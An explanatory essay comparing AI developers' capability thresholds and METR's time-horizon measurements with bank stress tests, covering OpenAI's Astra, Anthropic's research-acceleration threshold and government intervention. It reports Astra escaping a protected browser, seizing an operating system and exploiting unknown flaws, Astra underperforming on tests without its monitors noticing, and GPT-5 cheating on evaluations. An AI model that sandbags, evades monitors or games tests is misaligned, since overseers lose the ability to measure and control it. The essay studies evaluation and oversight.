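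By 1 September the verdict had changed to "crossed". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

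OpenAI released Astra two days later. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), calls Astra the company's first Critical model. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

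A reader of the 2025 framework might have expected a longer interruption, because OpenAI promised in it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, and it had continued the Astra training that met its new rules. Those rules were arguably the safeguards it had promised to specify, but OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and judged whether it had kept it.

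The leaders who approve a verdict at OpenAI also run the business, so they could pressure the tester more easily than anyone else. The framework also adds mild pressure by directing the safety advisers to recommend steps that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Under certain conditions, it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. There is no direct evidence that anyone pressured the advisers over Astra, and the first verdict delayed a major product.

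Developers may also have a motive to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because saying that a model may be too good at hacking also advertises its abilities. A bank gains nothing by announcing that it has failed a stress test. This motive is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that every self-declared crossing goes against the developer's interests.

The model itself could also distort the score. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't mean that Astra did so without being told to. If a model did, the tester might rule out an ability that the model had. In its framework, OpenAI recommends finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming the highest plausible score. Assuming the highest score makes a verdict of "cannot rule out" more likely.

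### A stricter third verdict than the one of 2018

The Federal Reserve's conditional approvals of 2018 were also a third verdict, but a lenient one for banks whose scores the Fed knew were too low. The developers of Opus 4 and Astra didn't know whether their models had crossed the threshold, and they applied the stricter treatment.

Like a conditional approval, a finding of "cannot rule out" lets the tester put off an awkward statement. This does little harm as long as the safeguards are the same as for a model that has crossed the threshold. If a developer created lighter safeguards for "cannot rule out" models, it would have a reason to leave them in that category and not run the test that would settle whether they had crossed. OpenAI did settle this question for Astra, after 25 days.

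### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic changed the consequences of crossing a threshold before it had to decide whether AI was doubling the pace of its research. In the third version of its policy, released in February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause by itself if its safeguards were inadequate (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

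Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with similar models have strong safeguards and Anthropic still has to catch up. Otherwise, when a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic mainly has to carry out a list of security and monitoring projects. It must also get an outside review if it has removed important information from its public risk report.

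Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. In the July revision, it decided not to count cases where progress would have been much slower without AI but is no faster than before, because progress might then continue at the same rate. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The verdicts that followed were all about a number close to two.

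| 2026 | Who | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Research much faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Just below two, and plausibly above |
| Early November | Anthropic, share-sale filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | About two |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended filing | Threshold met, on expected progress |

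Anthropic made the public August statement in its *Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company compared the speed of its research with how fast it would have gone without AI. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best tests of the relevant skills were no longer useful because the models did too well on them.

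METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its previous report, from February. The company had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk.

For the August report, METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. From the private report's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

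In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the estimate as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but, as with the bank at 4.4%, it reported which side of the line the estimate fell on and left out how close it was.

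### What METR could measure

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They studied surveys, staff numbers, spending on computing power, and test results for released and unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

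Anthropic's threshold of two is inside that interval, so the best available measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. If Anthropic applied the rule it used for Opus 4, this would be a clear case of "cannot rule out". But the current policy depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling, and it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to measure than the speed of progress. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which research often doesn't have.

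News reports left out most of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared the published report with Anthropic's definition and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

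### Expected rather than observed

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the verdict on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Either basis is enough under the policy, so the wording doesn't change what Anthropic has to do. But it affects how the earlier verdict looks, because Anthropic could now announce a crossing without agreeing with METR that its July models might have crossed the threshold.

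An expectation is also much harder to check than a measurement, and the policy doesn't say how far ahead the company should look. Most people would accept that the threshold had worked as an early warning if Anthropic expected a doubling within a month, but the policy's wording would also cover a doubling expected three years from now. A bank supervisor at least has to fix the date of the balance sheet and the length of the recession before calculating a ratio.

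Still, I would not count this flexibility only against Anthropic. A threshold based only on observed results would trigger after the acceleration had started, when there was less time to respond. The stress test is forward-looking for the same reason.

Anthropic had considerable documented leverage over METR. It could remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

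Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's earlier review, which covered the August report's section on misaligned models. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic made no redactions, and after Anthropic's comments METR changed some wording and methods but none of its conclusions. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. None of this shows that Anthropic biased METR's judgement, and METR published a conclusion that made the August report look too cautious about the speed-up.

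The pressure on Anthropic's own decision-makers mostly has to be inferred. The company acknowledges in its policy that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but only as a general remark. The share sale could have pushed them toward or away from declaring the threshold crossed. The news might have alarmed investors or excited them, and a company that leaves important facts out of a filing can face lawsuits. It probably also helped that Anthropic could say "crossed" in November 2026 without stopping any work, which it might not have been able to do under its 2025 policy.

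### When the government decides

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

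OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cybersecurity under its own framework, which allowed a release with safeguards. The government evidently doesn't treat a developer's verdict as final. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, whatever the order called it.

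The criteria are the main open question. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Publishing the framework might not explain the June decision, because the Commerce Department acted through export controls rather than the voluntary tests.

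The consequence for Anthropic was all-or-nothing, and much harsher than anything in its own policy. It lost the use of its two best products for nearly three weeks. It is less clear what the officials stood to lose. Keeping the models off the market would have done them little financial harm, but they could have faced complaints from customers and from people worried about losing ground to China. If they had allowed a model that then caused a disaster, they would have shared the blame. These are guesses about motives, and some of those motives would favor blocking a model while others would favor allowing it.

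The documented pressure came from the government, which ordered one company to withdraw its models and asked another to limit a release. After that, a developer that received a "voluntary" request for testing would have had good reason to agree. The dates alone don't establish whether Anthropic's lobbying, new safeguards or a second look at the evidence brought the models back.

Senators could challenge the Federal Reserve's leniency in 2018 because the minimums and the banks' ratios were public. They would need to know what the government had required before they could do the same for the models that returned on 1 July.

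## Graded AI test results and the limits of the comparison with banks

METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's pace of research, also publishes a time horizon, a number with no pass mark, for models from several companies. Other testers compare models with human workers, and Anthropic's risk reports rate dangers in phrases such as "very low". These results are the closest AI equivalents of a bank's published capital ratio, but they are less precise, and none automatically determines what a developer has to do.

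### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually works several times faster than that person.

METR's set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then tries each task six times, and each try either passes or fails, so this graded result is built from about a thousand pass/fail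 results.

METR then fits a curve to the results, using a formula that METR (2026) sets out and that can be rewritten as:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

Here is what the formula gives for an invented model with a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6:

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
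| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

To get an error range, METR draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, so that some tasks appear twice and others drop out, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide partly because the set has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest.

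By November the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### What the number adds to a verdict

Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the developer announced only verdicts, it would report "not crossed" for both models, and readers would see no change.

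With the numbers, readers could see that the horizon had more than doubled. The next doubling, to 24 hours, would take about two months at that pace, or 3.6 months at the slower pace METR measured in November, so the developer would have only a few months to prepare. Readers could also see that "not crossed" was too confident, because the error range for Opus 4.6 extended far past 24 hours.

People can also make forecasts from the numbers and check them later. In January 2026, Cotra's middle guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

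The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that different ways of treating the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But an error in those timings as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress. If models seemed to reach a 24-hour horizon in June, they might really have done so in February, or might not do so until October.

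METR's own checks show how much a result can depend on the tester's choices. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. If the threshold had been eight hours, leaving out the public tasks would have changed the verdict.

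In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and most of the alternatives it tried gave results within the published error range. Still, a formula that imposed stricter safeguards for each extra hour of horizon would sometimes have relaxed them for a better model.

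The time horizon also doesn't show how reliable a model has to be before it is dangerous. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. A criminal who can try an attack repeatedly may need it to work only occasionally, while a company that hands research over to a model without checking the work needs it to succeed far more than 50% of the time. The developer has to decide which level of reliability matters before it can use the time horizon to choose safeguards.

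Anyone setting an AI capability threshold also has to decide how much a test result means for real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons at 80% reliability with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a 24-hour horizon on the test would correspond to about 45 minutes of the company's own work. Naam extrapolated the estimates from a different index of AI ability rather than using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

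### Scores next to a human baseline

Comparing a model with people makes its score easier to understand, but the result depends on the task. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

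These separate results are useful for a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns whether AI can replace the company's researchers. Readers would not learn from a verdict of "not crossed" that the models could already do much of the coding but lacked judgement.

A human baseline can also turn a graded score back into a pass mark, much as analysts did when they revived the 5.5% mark for European banks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A reader would need both results to see that two models clearly lead the index and that all six still fall short of the employee standard.

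METR's task lengths also depend on which people it times. Its professionals are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so a task that METR counts as two hours long might take an experienced employee much less time. A model could beat the freelancer and still be slower or worse than the employee it was supposed to replace.

### Risk levels in words

In 2025 Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe. That wording is still vague, because one reader might consider a risk of 1 in 100 significant and another might set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. A probability would remove that ambiguity, though it could make a guess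 look like a measurement.

Risk ratings given in words can at least be ranked. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records that Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low" in February 2026 and as "low" by August. Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

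A risk level also measures something different from a capability threshold. A model can become much more capable while the risk stays low, if the safeguards are good enough or the model has little tendency to misuse its abilities. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and still think it plausible that the models had crossed the capability threshold. Similarly, a bank with plenty of capital can lose a lot in the adverse scenario and still finish with a high capital ratio.

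### No common unit and no common scenario

Regulators measure every bank's capital in money, so a billion dollars of losses uses up a billion dollars of capital at any bank. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no comparable scale. One more point on a benchmark could be a trivial improvement or a huge one, so scores can show roughly which model is better but not by how much.

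Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The lack of a common unit weakens the case for graded consequences. Above its floor, the stress capital buffer rises in step with a bank's projected losses, but nobody knows how much extra security a model needs for each additional hour of time horizon. A threshold is easier to use, because the developer only has to pick one point on the scale and judge whether the model is above it. Scores are still worth publishing, because readers can use them to rank models and follow a trend.

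Banks in the same stress test also face the same hypothetical recession, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds. "Crossed" at Anthropic and "Critical" at OpenAI can refer to very different speeds of AI research. This difference strengthens the case for graded results from a shared test, because readers could apply one standard to every company. It does little to support publishing scores that each developer selects, since a developer could leave out the tests that made its model look most dangerous.

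METR's time horizons come closest to a shared test, but they don't cover every model. METR measures public models, while developers may already be using stronger ones internally. In mid-2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can't leave a bank like JPMorgan Chase out of a year's test for lack of staff time.

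### Tests that wear out and models that may hold back

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks, which lowered the top of the error range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By 8 May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it moved to longer tasks. A bank supervisor can test banks against a deeper recession next year without changing what a capital ratio means, but METR had to replace part of its test within a year.

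When models complete nearly every task in a test, small differences between their scores mean little, and the graded result becomes something like a pass for all of them. This weakens the case for tying safeguards to a particular score, or for basing a threshold on one test. A threshold that describes a real-world ability, such as replacing a company's researchers, can stay in place while the tests change. But then somebody has to judge what each new test shows, and outsiders will find the verdict harder to check.

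Results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. METR normally spends at least one or two weeks on a model. It first tries the model on a few practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model access to tools, and fixes failures that aren't the model's fault. Skipping this preparation would probably lower the score. After the main test, METR checks whether the model cheated and whether any limits kept it from finishing its work.

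If a developer tests its own models and a formula sets the safeguards, any reduction in testing effort could lower the score and earn the developer a lighter requirement. With a pass/fail threshold, this matters only for models near the threshold. The effect of effort on scores therefore weakens the case for graded consequences. But it strengthens the case for publishing scores along with the method, because another team that gets a higher score has shown that the published one was too low. If the developer announces only "not crossed", other teams have no score to try to beat.

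A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although the review also found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so it had to trust the company on some points.

Bank loans can't hold back during a test, although bankers can rearrange them beforehand. If a model did hold back, its score and its verdict would both be wrong, but published scores have a small advantage. If one model had a horizon of 27 hours and its more expensive successor had one of 12, people would ask why, whereas two verdicts of "not crossed" wouldn't look odd.

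### Examiners without a regulator behind them

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company host a team of outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. He cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff.

On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likened them to resident bank examiners, the officials who work full-time at a large bank. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

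Gyges (2026) had already responded to Amodei's essay in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

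Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but that doesn't address friendships. The evaluators' lack of authority is the biggest difference from banking. A bank can't send its examiners home. It also can't black out findings it wants to keep from competitors, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's assessment.

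METR publishes its conclusions, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models. Repeatable tests would let others check METR's work, which they can't do when it relies on redacted evidence.

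In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report. A subpoena would provide the legal power that METR lacks, but only for one report.

AI has no equivalent of a bank supervisor, which weakens the case for replacing thresholds with graded results. The European Banking Authority could drop its pass mark because a supervisor still studied each bank's ratios and could order it to raise capital. Nobody outside Anthropic has a regular duty to set requirements based on METR's estimate of the company's speed. The US government can force a model off the market, as it did in June 2026, but it has published no rule that connects this power to a score.

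### The case for a firm line

Without a regulator, commitments made in advance must partly take the place of regulation. METR has supported such commitments since 2023, when it described responsible scaling policies as a promising way to reduce catastrophic risks. Under these policies, developers link safeguards to what their models can do.

The main argument for setting a threshold before a model exists is that the developer can think about the right safeguards without knowing what they will cost. Once the model is ready, each week of delay costs money, and a company that has only a score can always decide the score isn't quite high enough to matter. If the company has already committed to a threshold, it can avoid the safeguards only by breaking or changing that commitment, and people can see it do either.

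A pass/fail threshold also lets outsiders check whether a company has crossed it. Because Anthropic had defined its threshold, Cotra could say before the company did that it had been crossed. If Anthropic had published only the speed of its research, she could have called the number alarming, but she couldn't have pointed to a commitment that it triggered.

The obvious weakness is that a developer can revise its own threshold, as Anthropic did twice with this one in 2026, whereas a bank can't change its pass mark. But a developer that has to record each revision leaves evidence that it changed its mind, and such evidence would be harder to find if it had never set a threshold.

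A firm threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Opus 4.6's result had an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. It would have crossed a 24-hour threshold in February 2026 if the rule had been to use the top of that range, but not if the rule had been to use the central estimate. Choosing the rule before the test prevents the developer from picking whichever answer suits it afterwards.
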